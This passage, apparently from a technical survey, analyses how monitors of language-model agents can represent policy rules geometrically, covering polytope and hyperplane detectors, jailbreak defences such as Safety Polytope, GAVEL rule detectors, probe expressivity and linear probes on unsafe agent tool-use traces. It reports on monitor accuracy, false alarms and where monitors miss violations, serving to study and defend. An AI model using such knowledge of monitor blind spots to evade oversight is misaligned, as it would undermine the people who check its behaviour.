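A compliance monitor can use more than one hyperplane. For the refund agent, it can compute n − e + 1/2 for the notice rule and a − l + 1/2 for the approval rule, and accept a trace only if both numbers are positive. This classifies all sixteen combinations of atoms correctly without products, because an unneeded approval no longer affects the score for the notice rule. Bun and Juvekar's exponential lower bound doesn't apply, since it concerns a single hyperplane. On this view, the detectors for each part of a policy can be linear, but explicit logic should combine them.

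### Which shapes survive "and", "or" and "not"

If each condition corresponds to a region of space, "and" is the overlap of two regions, "or" is their union and "not" is everything outside a region. The table shows whether each operation, applied to regions of one type, always produces a region of the same type. A *polytope* is the region where several linear inequalities all hold, and each inequality contributes one flat side, or *facet*. A *convex cone* contains the sum of any two of its points and every positive multiple of each point.

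| Shape | "And" | "Or" | "Not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfspace | no | no | yes |
| Box with sides parallel to the axes | yes | no | no |
| Polytope | yes | no | no |
| Convex cone | yes | no | no |

Polytopes suit rule sets because all the rules must hold at once. Each if-then rule between two atoms is a halfspace, and so is a rule that allows alternatives, such as "a manager or a director approves". A policy made of k such rules is therefore a polytope with at most k facets. Two facets are enough for the policy that also requires an email or a letter, and for the one about refunds to a card or in store credit. In the plane of the weekday circle, three lines capture "payments only on Monday, Wednesday or Friday" by cutting off Tuesday, Thursday and the weekend respectively.

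With 0-1 atoms, a polytope can represent any rule set, because one facet can always cut off a single corner of the cube. But it may need a very large number of facets. For example, the maintenance switch must end where it started, so a trace that flips it an odd number of times breaks the rule. Any two such traces differ in at least two tools. Swapping their values for one of those tools gives two compliant traces with the same sum, so a facet that cuts off both violations also cuts off a compliant trace. Each facet can therefore remove only one violation, and 20 tools require 524,288 facets.

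With other kinds of features, a polytope may fail to separate allowed actions from violations, however many facets it has. Suppose refunds below £50 are allowed, refunds above £500 go through a separate approved process, and amounts in between are forbidden. If the only coordinate is the amount, any polytope that contains £20 and £600 also contains £200. In this case the violations fill a polytope, so a developer has to know which side of the boundary is convex.

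The same choice arises with boxes. The notice rule allows 00, 01 and 11, and the smallest box containing those points also contains the violation, 10. But the box given by e > 1/2 and n < 1/2 contains only the violation.

### Embeddings of logic

Researchers have used these shapes to represent logical relations between attributes. The usual method gives each attribute a vector and estimates the probability that something has the attribute by applying the logistic function σ to an inner product. *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings* (Schockaert, 2021) shows that this method has difficulty with the relation "a mother is a female parent". The probability of "mother" cannot equal the product of the probabilities of "female" and "parent" everywhere in the space, because at the zero vector all three probabilities are 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

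Box embeddings avoid this by giving each attribute a region. The box for "mother" can be exactly the overlap of the boxes for "female" and "parent". Schockaert also lists proposals that use polytopes or axis-aligned cones. Cones have a natural substitute for "not", the *polar cone*, which consists of all points whose inner product with every point of the original cone is zero or negative. Some points lie in neither cone, such as (1, −1) when the original cone consists of the points in the plane with no negative coordinate. Such a point could stand for "unknown", and a monitor might refer such cases to a person, but the final compliance verdict still has to be yes or no.

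Schockaert also studied a less demanding goal. A system is given some attributes of a case, averages their vectors, and predicts another attribute if the average has a large enough inner product with that attribute's own vector. Schockaert asked whether the vectors can be chosen, with no limit on the number of dimensions, so that the system predicts exactly the attributes that follow from a given set of dependencies.

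A single linear boundary cannot capture some simple dependencies. Suppose a refund is authorised if the customer has a receipt and the original card, or if a manager and a director both approve. The averages for receipt-and-card and for manager-and-director must reach the threshold, while those for receipt-and-manager and card-and-director must not. Both pairs of averages have the same sum, so the requirements contradict each other in any number of dimensions.

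Replacing the threshold with a distance solves this example. If the vectors are (−1, 0) for the receipt, (1, 0) for the card, (0, −1) for the manager and (0, 1) for the director, the averages of the two authorised pairs are at the origin. The averages of the mixed pairs are about 0.71 away, so a circle of radius 1/2 around the origin separates the authorised pairs from the mixed ones. But Schockaert proved that this method also fails when the mixed pairs must imply another attribute.

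Taking the largest value in each coordinate, instead of the average, works for every set of dependencies of this type. The system then predicts an attribute only if every coordinate is at least as large as in that attribute's vector. Four coordinates are enough to decide whether the refund is authorised:

| Fact | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Receipt | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Card | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Manager approves | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
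| Director approves | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Refund authorised | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Receipt and card give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do manager and director, but receipt and manager give only (1, 1, 1, 0). The prediction requires four linear inequalities to hold at once, so it succeeds by using several pieces.

This method cannot handle exceptions, because learning another fact never lowers a coordinate. But compliance with an if-then rule can be lost and regained as events are added. A trace with no events complies, adding an export makes it non-compliant, and adding a notice makes it compliant again. Schockaert showed that averages can handle such cases if the system replaces negative coordinates with 0 before applying the threshold, as a ReLU neuron does. Two dimensions are enough for the refund rules. Let an export be (1, 0), a notice (−1, 0), a large refund (0, 1) and an approval (0, −1). After the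 ReLU, the average is (0, 0) if the trace obeys both rules and has a positive coordinate otherwise. The ReLU removes any surplus of notices or approvals before the system adds the scores, so a surplus under one rule cannot offset a violation of the other.

### Learning the pieces from verdicts

A developer may have traces labelled safe or unsafe without knowing which rule each unsafe trace broke. Chen, As and Krause (2025) proposed Safety Polytope (SaP) for this situation in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. SaP learns a polytope in a language model's activation space and treats everything outside it as unsafe, without changing the model's weights.

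The method first passes the activations through a *concept encoder*, which is a linear layer followed by ReLUs, with 16,384 outputs in the main experiments. Let f be the resulting feature vector. Facet k has a weight vector φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and an example is safe if φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k. Apart from two penalties, one for large weights and one that keeps most features near zero, training minimises

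Σ_safe Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ) + Σ_unsafe max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z).

The number κ is a desired safety gap. A safe example adds to the loss unless it lies inside all the facets by at least κ. An unsafe example only needs to lie outside one facet, z, which the algorithm assigns to it.

The refund rules show why it matters which facet a trace is assigned to. Suppose the features are the raw atoms, the facets are e − n ≤ 1/2 and l − a ≤ 1/2, and κ = 1/2. The trace with an export, no notice and an approved small refund lies outside the notice facet by exactly 1/2, so it adds nothing to the loss if the algorithm assigns it there. If the algorithm assigned it to the approval facet instead, it would add 2, and training would start to distort a facet that was already correct.

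Chen and colleagues first assign each unsafe example to the facet it violates most. To keep the examples from concentrating on a few facets, the algorithm then moves randomly chosen examples to other facets they also violate when this spreads the assignments more evenly. The target entropy is half the maximum, which for K facets corresponds to using about √K of them equally. With 50 facets, that is about seven, and the team did find that many facets stayed inactive.

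In the main experiments, the team trained classifiers on activations from three models responding to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For comparison, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network, with about as many parameters as the polytope. The test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Classifier | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
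| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Polytope | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |
| MLP with five more layers | 91.1 | 90.7 | 86.1 |

The polytope classified less accurately than the plain MLP on every model, but it was much better for correcting the models' behaviour. Whenever the activations left the polytope, the system moved them back towards it, changing them as little as possible. Across nine kinds of attack, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2. One gradient-based attack on Llama2 succeeded 30% of the time without a defence. The polytope reduced that rate to 0.4%, while the same procedure with the MLP reduced it only to 27.1%. Ministral sometimes produced incoherent text under attack with the polytope in place, which may account for part of its improvement.

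The facets also specialised to some extent, although the training data had no category labels. In an analysis of texts about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to kidnapping and another mainly to bullying. This specialisation depended partly on the concept encoder. Without it, a single facet often responded to many kinds of harm.

### Is one plane enough?

Better results with many facets do not show that one facet would fail. Chen and colleagues tested a single facet on BeaverTails, a set of 330,000 labelled texts covering 14 categories of harm. With all the data pooled, its accuracy was close to that of many facets.

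| Classifier | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One facet | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Several facets | 82.2 | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| MLP | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 |

The single facet operated on the concept encoder's ReLU features, so it was not a linear probe of the original activations. As the two-dimensional refund example showed, a ReLU layer followed by one hyperplane can produce a boundary with several linear pieces. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether one hyperplane would have been enough on the original activations.

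The results for individual categories are probably less reliable than the pooled figures. On texts about animal abuse, one facet scored exactly 50% on Ministral in every run, no better than guessing, but 93.5% on Qwen2, where it beat every larger number of facets. It seems more likely that training failed to find a good hyperplane for Ministral than that none existed. Several other entries are identical for Llama2 and Ministral, including their standard deviations.

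In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked how many planes each category needs. Starting from random planes on Qwen2-1.5B, they found that the best number ranged from 5 to 25 in their main comparison. For some categories, adding planes meant that each unsafe text violated more of them, but accuracy stayed flat, so many of the planes were redundant.

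They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Engels and colleagues used to find circular features. With its features, two planes worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Three planes worked best for another category, and the sexually explicit category has no reported result. The accuracies for the instruction-tuned version ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. Uehara and colleagues regard these results as suggestive evidence that the boundaries have a simple linear description.

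But nobody tried a single plane in these experiments. The sweep from random planes started at two. With the autoencoder, the procedure grouped the unsafe texts into clusters, gave each cluster a plane, and chose the number of clusters with the highest *silhouette score*. This score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it needs at least two clusters. The list of candidates included one, but the procedure could never choose it. "Two is best" therefore describes how the unsafe texts clustered, and doesn't show whether a single plane would have classified them just as well. The team reports no sweep of accuracy against the number of planes on Qwen3.5-9B.

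Results were also worse with fewer planes on the smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. For the child abuse category, two planes with the autoencoder gave 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for five planes from a random start.

Uehara and colleagues also tested curved pieces. They modeled each unsafe region as a circular cone around an axis, with an angle α that could be adjusted in training. At α = 90° the cone is a halfspace, so the method includes flat boundaries as a special case. In one experiment with 36 pieces covering all the harm categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat planes reached 94.0%. The team attributes the planes' lower score to weight vectors of very different lengths, which the cone method rescales automatically, so the gain may not come from the curved shape.

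A comparison within each category supports that reading. When planes and cones both started from the autoencoder's clusters, the cones were more accurate in five categories, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Under the best reported training schedule, the cones had an average angle of 87°, which made them almost flat. The cones were much narrower in a few categories, such as child abuse, where the gain in accuracy was 1.7 percentage points.

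Despite its high accuracy on BeaverTails, the polytope was also not a very selective monitor. On 482 separate prompts, Qwen2-1.5B without any added defence blocked 82.4% of harmful requests and allowed 96.5% of helpful ones. With the polytope, it blocked 84.1% of harmful requests but allowed only 89.3% of helpful ones.

### Detectors for the parts, with rules on top

A developer who knows the policy doesn't need to learn its structure from verdicts. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train detectors for small elements of behaviour and let people write rules about them. The 23 elements include "threaten", "build trust", "create content" and "taxation". The rule for a scam in which someone impersonates a tax authority is

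threaten AND taxation.

The phishing rule requires "create content" and at least one of "tell the user to click", "tell the user to provide something" or "personal information".

To train the detector for an element, the team collects about 300 short texts that express it, asks the language model to revise each one while thinking about the element, and records the outputs of the model's attention layers during the revision. The detector is a small nonlinear recurrent network that reads five tokens at a time, so GAVEL is evidence for combining parts through logic but not for making those parts linear. During a conversation, a *presence vector* stores a 1 for every element the detector has found so far, and the system checks each rule against that vector after every token.

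The team tested nine kinds of misuse, with 100 harmful conversations for each and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless conversations) was 96%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained directly on whole categories of misuse. The direct classifier's false-alarm rate averaged 7% and was 35% on phishing, while GAVEL's was at most 2% in every category.

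Other figures in the same work are less favourable. In a comparison of different types of activations, the chosen type detected 89% to 100% of harmful conversations, depending on the category, but raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless conversations related to racism and 14% of those related to shopping scams. In the main comparison, both of these false-alarm rates were 0%. On everyday conversations, the false-alarm rate was 8.8% for one collection and 0.8% for another. At 8.8%, a service that handles a million harmless chats a day would get 88,000 false alarms a day.

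The refund policy would become

(export AND NOT notice) OR (large AND NOT approval),

with one detector for each of the four atoms. The framework allows "not", but none of the nine published rules uses it. The test results therefore don't show how well GAVEL handles duties, where the violation consists partly of something the agent failed to do. For such rules, a detector that misses a notice creates a false alarm.

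Like the refund atoms, a presence vector cannot express order, because it records only whether each element has appeared. Checking the vector after every token partly solves this. If the agent pays before getting approval, "payment AND NOT approval" becomes true, so the monitor catches the first breach of the rule that approval must come first. But the method fails for the rule that every export has a notice at the same step or later. The monitor misses an export that follows the only notice, because the notice is already in the vector, and it raises a false alarm after an export whose notice has not yet appeared. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave such dynamic rules to future work.

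GAVEL can also give a rule a continuous score, the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities, for users who want an adjustable threshold. The logarithm of that score is the average of the elements' log-probabilities, so the threshold defines a single hyperplane in the space of log-probabilities. A strong element can't fully make up for a missing one, because a probability never exceeds 1 and its logarithm never exceeds 0. If a rule has two elements, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, its score is about 0.10. This protection weakens as rules get longer. With nine elements at 0.99 and a tenth at 0.01, the score is still 0.63, although a required element is almost certainly absent. Using the lowest probability as the score would avoid this.

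### Products instead of explicit logic

A probe can also compute "and" by multiplying. Suppose a layer's activation vector is z and the inner products ⟨b, z⟩ and ⟨c, z⟩ recover the export and notice atoms. Their product is

en = Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢ cⱼ zᵢ zⱼ,

which is a weighted sum of products of two activations. A probe that includes such products can therefore express the whole violation count, e − en + l − la, even if the layer stores only the atoms.

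In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes with products of up to five activations. A layer with 5,000 activations has 25 million ordered pairs, so they represented the products of two with a weighted sum of 64 squares, Σᵣ λᵣ⟨uᵣ, z⟩², rather than a separate weight for each pair. This takes about 320,000 parameters. The higher-degree parts use higher powers in the same way.

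If-then rules fit this form well. For 0-1 atoms, the violation indicator of the notice rule is

e − en = ((e − n) + (e − n)²)/2.

Each if-then rule needs one square and some linear terms, so 64 squares could cover 64 such rules, as long as every atom can be read accurately from the layer.

The team trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added higher-degree terms one degree at a time. A monitor can stop after the linear part if the result is clear and compute the products only for doubtful cases. With suitable thresholds, this method often matched the full probe while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

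They compared the probes' F1 scores on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

| Model | Linear probe | Degree-5 probe | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
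| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% on some models for particular categories of harm. The overall gains are small compared with the drop in the linear probes' scores from the validation data, where they were between 95 and 98, to the test data. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from prompts that differ from the training data, and products do little to reduce those errors.

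These results are weak evidence about rule sets, because a harmful prompt does not have to be a combination of separate conditions. Even for the refund rules, the best weights found earlier misclassified only one of the sixteen combinations, so a benchmark where that combination is rare would show almost no benefit from products. The XOR experiments on LLaMA-2 also suggest that the activations may already contain some of the products, so a linear probe could use them without having to compute them.

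### When the parts make mistakes

The main objection to building a verdict from parts is that their errors accumulate. Suppose each atom detector for the refund agent is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, and consider a trace in which nothing notable happened. The monitor reports a breach of the notice rule if it wrongly detects an export and correctly detects no notice. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%. The false-alarm rate is 3.9% with both refund rules and 18% with ten such rules on separate atoms. To get the ten-rule rate down to 1%, the developer would need detectors that are wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

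Combining detectors can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose a violation requires three elements, each with its own detector. If each detector finds its element 95% of the time, the monitor catches only 86% of violations. But if each detector wrongly fires 5% of the time, all three fire in only about one harmless case in 8,000. Joining rules with "or" instead produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

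Once a presence vector marks an element as present, the mark stays, so false detections are a bigger problem in long conversations. A detector that wrongly fires on 0.1% of five-token segments has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tokens, if the errors are independent. A single error then affects every rule that uses the element for the rest of the conversation. Keeping marks for less time would limit the effect of each error, but it would also miss violations whose parts are far apart.

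Small errors accumulate in a single linear score, and separate thresholds can prevent this. In the earlier example, the sum of 100 noisy rule indicators flagged about 16% of compliant traces. If the monitor instead compares each indicator with 1/2 before combining them, every threshold is ten standard deviations from a compliant value, and false alarms from this source practically disappear. Separate thresholds do not help when a detector is confidently wrong.

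Defenders of the approach also point out that developers can test and repair each detector separately. With 20 atoms, they have only 20 detectors to test, whereas a classifier for the whole policy has over a million possible combinations to test. If the monitor keeps missing notices, the developer can collect more examples of notices and retrain that detector alone. Testing detectors separately is not enough if a detector behaves differently when several elements occur together. GAVEL's training texts each target one element, but in its tests 54% of the detected harmful conversations had tokens with several active elements, so the detectors worked on at least some combinations.

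The other advantage is that the pieces and their training data can be reused. "Create content" appears in four of GAVEL's nine rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same training texts to build detectors for four different language models. Although the texts were in English, the system detected 86% to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%. The shop could add "if the agent sends a notice, a manager approves it" to the refund agent's policy without collecting new data, because it already has detectors for both atoms.

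## Do trained models keep the history that a temporal rule needs?

GAVEL's presence vector cannot express order, and most of the other experiments so far tested only what a text or trace contained. The order rule has a linear boundary once the representation includes the state of its automaton ("waiting", "approved" or "broken"). But a linear probe usually reads a single activation vector, often the one at the last token, and the payment may have come thousands of tokens earlier. The probe can succeed only if the network has carried the state forward to the token being probed, in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

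A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and has to keep everything it will need later in one vector of fixed size. A *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token. In each layer, a step called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, so at the end of the trace a transformer can look up an old approval instead of carrying it along. The information it can retrieve depends on how attention selects tokens and on the number of layers.

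### Which temporal rules a transformer can decide

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies transformers with *hard attention*, in which each position takes information only from the one other position with the highest score. It proves that, without separate information about position, these transformers can decide exactly the rules that temporal logic can express, including the order rule and both versions of the notice rule.

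For the order rule, two attention steps are enough. On the trace "pay, approve, pay", the transformer would compute these values at each position:

| | Pay | Approve | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This call is a payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An approval came earlier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| This call is an unapproved payment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An unapproved payment has occurred by now | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row takes one attention step, which attends to the most recent approval and outputs 1 if there is one. Each entry in the third row combines the entries of the first two rows at the same position. The last row takes a second attention step, and its final entry is the automaton's "broken" coordinate.

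The maintenance-switch rule is outside this class if the agent can use the tools any number of times, because no formula of temporal logic can require an even number of flips in traces of every length. The automaton for this rule has just two states, so a small automaton doesn't guarantee that a transformer can track the rule.

The number of layers also matters. Suppose the agent must never make k payments with no approval between them. Yang and colleagues proved that k attention layers are enough to check this rule, but k − 1 are not, however many attention steps each layer runs in parallel.

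Real transformers use *soft attention*, a weighted average over all the earlier positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, analysed soft attention when every number has a fixed number of bits, as it does on real hardware. Again without position information, these transformers can decide exactly the rules that need only one temporal operator, "at some earlier step". With P for this operator, the order rule is

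¬P(pay ∧ ¬P approve).

When evaluated just after the trace ends, the formula means that the agent never made a payment without an earlier approval. No such formula expresses the rule that every export has a notice at the same step or later. To check this rule, a monitor must determine whether a notice has come since the last export, but P can express only that one came at some point.

Equivalently, a rule belongs to this class exactly when its smallest deterministic automaton never returns to a state it has left. Piecewise testable rules must also meet a second condition, so this class is larger. It includes the order rule but not the notice rule.

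Limited precision makes even P difficult to compute. A transformer can check for an earlier approval by spreading attention evenly over all the earlier approvals, but if there are too many, each one's weight rounds to 0 and the check misses them. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer that attends only to approvals where the first layer still detected an earlier approval. The number of these is limited, so their weights don't round to 0.

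### What small networks learn

Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps. The table shows some of their rules, translated into tool calls, with the best percentage accuracy from 15 training runs.

| Rule | Expressible with P alone | Transformer | LSTM |
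| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first call is an identity check | yes | 100 | 100 |
| A payment follows an approval at some point | yes | 100 | 100 |
| The last call is a notice | no | 64.8 | 100 |
| A payment directly follows an approval somewhere | no | 62.1 | 100 |
| Approvals and payments alternate strictly | no | 87.7 | 100 |
| The number of switch flips is even | no | 52.1 | 100 |

The first rule resembles the identity check in τ-bench. The third is nearly the same as the notice rule, because a trace of exports and notices has an unanswered export exactly when it ends with an export.

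Training does not always find a solution, even when one exists. For the rule "the string contains an *a*", which needs a single use of P, the transformer averaged 88.8% over the 15 runs, although its best run scored 100%.

These failures don't carry over directly to commercial language models, which normally receive information about each token's position. Li and Cotterell show that this information corresponds to extra predicates in the logic and can enlarge the class of rules a model can recognize. Yang and colleagues also cite proofs that some transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if they can write out polynomially many tokens of intermediate steps before answering. But this doesn't help a probe on the activations of a model that has just read a trace, because the model hasn't written any steps.

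### Linear at the output

If a network of this kind correctly decides whether a trace obeys a rule, the boundary between compliant and non-compliant traces at its last layer is a hyperplane, because its final step is a weighted sum and a threshold. The transformers that Yang and colleagues construct always output +1/2 or −1/2, so the gap between the two kinds of trace does not shrink as traces get longer.

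This doesn't cover a network trained for another purpose. The last layer of a language model has to rank possible next tokens, so it has a hyperplane for the order rule only if training for prediction happened to preserve the rule's state up to that layer.

In a separate experiment, Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict the next letter and then looked for automaton states in the models' activations. In one of the languages, one letter was forbidden before the first *a* and another was forbidden after it. In a mirror-image language, the dividing point was the last *a*. Its automaton has to return to earlier states because a later *a* can always move the dividing point. Li and Cotterell joined the outputs of all the layers into one vector and trained a linear classifier to identify the current state from it.

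The states were linearly separable for the first language but mixed together for its mirror image, where even a non-linear probe did not identify them perfectly. The best transformer still predicted a permitted letter 98.3% of the time in the mirror-image language. Good next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks a rule's state, especially if the state rarely affects which tokens are possible.

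### Belief states

An automaton's state is certain once the trace is known. In ordinary text, much of what determines the next words is hidden, so a good predictor has to keep probabilities instead. Researchers study this with *hidden Markov models*, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the new belief after seeing x is

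η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a process repeats "0, 1, random bit" forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 0 should assign probability 2/3 to its being the fixed 0 and 1/3 to its being the random bit. If the second token is also 0, the first must have been the random bit and the second the fixed 0, so the third must be 1.

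Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. In a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 activations of the last layer. When they fitted it on only 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the regression.

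The second process emits two random bits and then their XOR, over and over. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the last, and succeeded only when the team joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. The distances between belief states in that representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

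A failed probe on one layer doesn't prove that the network has lost the history a compliance monitor needs. The last layer may be an especially bad place to look, because distinctions that don't affect the next token can disappear before that layer. For example, "approved" and "waiting" may lead to the same next word for a long time.

According to the theory behind these experiments, an optimal predictor has to distinguish two pasts if they lead to different probabilities at any point in the future. Otherwise, it can merge them without predicting any worse. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved payment and nothing in the later text depends on it. A perfect predictor of that text could then discard information about the violation, even though the trace still breaks the order rule. A language model's activations are therefore most likely to lose breaches that have no later consequences in the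 text.

Shai and colleagues also note that a model can predict well without linear representations. A hand-built transformer solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training apparently favours linear representations here, and another researcher found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their transformers used the belief states to make predictions.

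### Belief states in larger language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They did not train the models on these processes, so the models had to infer each process from its string. Predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The team fitted linear probes on 1,000 positions from the last quarter of each string and tested them on the other 4,000 in that quarter.

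At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and process. It was extremely low when the team shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones. The team also changed the activations in the subspace that the probes had identified. Replacing the belief state with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, while setting an appropriate belief left them about as accurate as before. So the models seem to use the belief state to make predictions.

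It is less clear how far back the models' memory goes. Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor given only the last few letters. The median window was between 3.4 and 4.7 letters, depending on the type of process, and the maximum was 11. Balcells and colleagues found evidence that the activations contain more than the final output uses, but these processes do not test long memory. An approval has to count in full even after 200 unrelated tool calls, when a summary of recent events would no longer include it.

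### Reading the sequence itself

A network may also keep the sequence of events rather than the state of any rule. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that activations often bind contents, called *fillers*, to places in a structure, called *roles*. In a trace, the fillers could be tool calls and the roles their positions. Each filler has a vector fᵢ and each role a vector rᵢ, and the activation vector is

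h = W · vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is a table of every filler coordinate multiplied by every role coordinate. The operation vec flattens the sum of these tables into one long list, which the matrix W and the vector b map into the network's activation space.

If the role vectors are linearly independent, each position has a vector u whose inner product is 1 with that position's role and 0 with all the others. Multiplying the table by u leaves only the filler at that position. Since this is a linear operation, a linear probe can read which call came third, as long as W has not destroyed the information.

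Zhang and McCoy tested this on recurrent networks that perfectly copied or reversed sequences of six tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 20. In the simplest type of network, linear probes identified the token at every position with at least 99.8% accuracy. In two gated types, the probes did much worse on some positions. For reversed sequences, accuracy on the first token was 58.7% in a GRU and 65.9% in an LSTM. These networks must still have stored that token, because they output it correctly. A linear probe can therefore miss history that the network stores and uses.

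One possible reason is that a network stores events by size rather than direction. Zhang and McCoy cite work by Csordás and colleagues from 2024, in which recurrent networks learned to represent the token at each position by its own order of magnitude. A simplified version shows why this defeats linear probes. Suppose each of three calls is an approval (+1) or a payment (−1), and the network stores only the number

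h = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃.

The sign of h gives the first call. The second call is an approval when h is 7, 5, −1 or −3 and a payment when h is 3, 1, −5 or −7, so no single threshold on h separates approvals from payments. A decoder has to find the first call, subtract its contribution and then take the sign of what remains.

The same number can be used to check the order rule, because a trace of approvals and payments complies exactly when it starts with an approval. The trace can also contain other calls if they count as 0. In a trace of T calls, an approval at position i gets the weight 2^(T−i) and a payment gets −2^(T−i). The trace complies exactly when the weights add up to at least 0. So whenever a linear probe can read every position, the order rule is linear for traces of limited length.

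A linear boundary that checks order from the individual calls has a very small margin. An early approval has to outweigh all the later payments, and an early payment has to outweigh all the later approvals, so the weights must roughly double with each step back. In a trace of 20 calls, the first call needs 524,288 times the weight of the last, and a small error in reading it would swamp the last calls. Accurate position probes are therefore not enough to show that an order monitor would work. A network that stores whether the rule has been broken in one coordinate would not need such uneven weights.

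Zhang and McCoy tested large language models only on short sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In Qwen3-8B, linear probes at each sentence's final full stop identified the subject, verb and object with more than 99.8% accuracy. This is useful for rules about who approved what, but the sentences all had the same structure and differed in only three words.

### Reading violations from agent traces

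In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested linear probes on the traces of tool-using agents. They distinguish *harmful content*, which is visible in a request or an action, from *unsafe tool use*, which depends on whether an action fits the rest of the trace. For example, if a user asks an agent only to review an invoice and the agent pays the right amount to the right supplier, no single message in the trace looks harmful.

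To isolate unsafe tool use, the experiment used 180 pairs of traces from the benchmark TraceSafe. The traces in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the *schema* of the tool that the agent called, meaning the description of its inputs. In one pair, the safe version describes a login tool with the inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and does not describe them. The agent then sends a real password to the tool.

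At each layer, Jiao and Anderson took the activation vector at the last token of each trace and subtracted the average for safe traces from the average for unsafe ones. They scored each trace by its position along the resulting direction, then measured how often the unsafe trace in a new pair scored higher than the safe one. Chance would give a rate of 0.5. The rate reached 0.98 in general language models and 0.94 in *guard models*, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. Yet the guard models' own output scores were at or below chance on the same pairs.

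To test whether the direction merely detected a badly described tool, Jiao and Anderson created a control trace by making the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the unsafe trace scored above the safe one in 98.1% of pairs, but the control trace scored above the safe one in only 54.4%. The unsafe trace also scored above the control in 95.6% of cases. The last token's activations therefore combined information from two distant parts of the trace, the tool's description and the later call.

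The label is open to argument because neither trace was run again after the edit, and sending a password to a login tool is arguably equally safe under both descriptions. The guards' outputs might be at chance because their training used a different idea of safety. The experiment is stronger evidence that a specific mismatch is linearly readable than that the models represent it as dangerous.

### Two directions, one score

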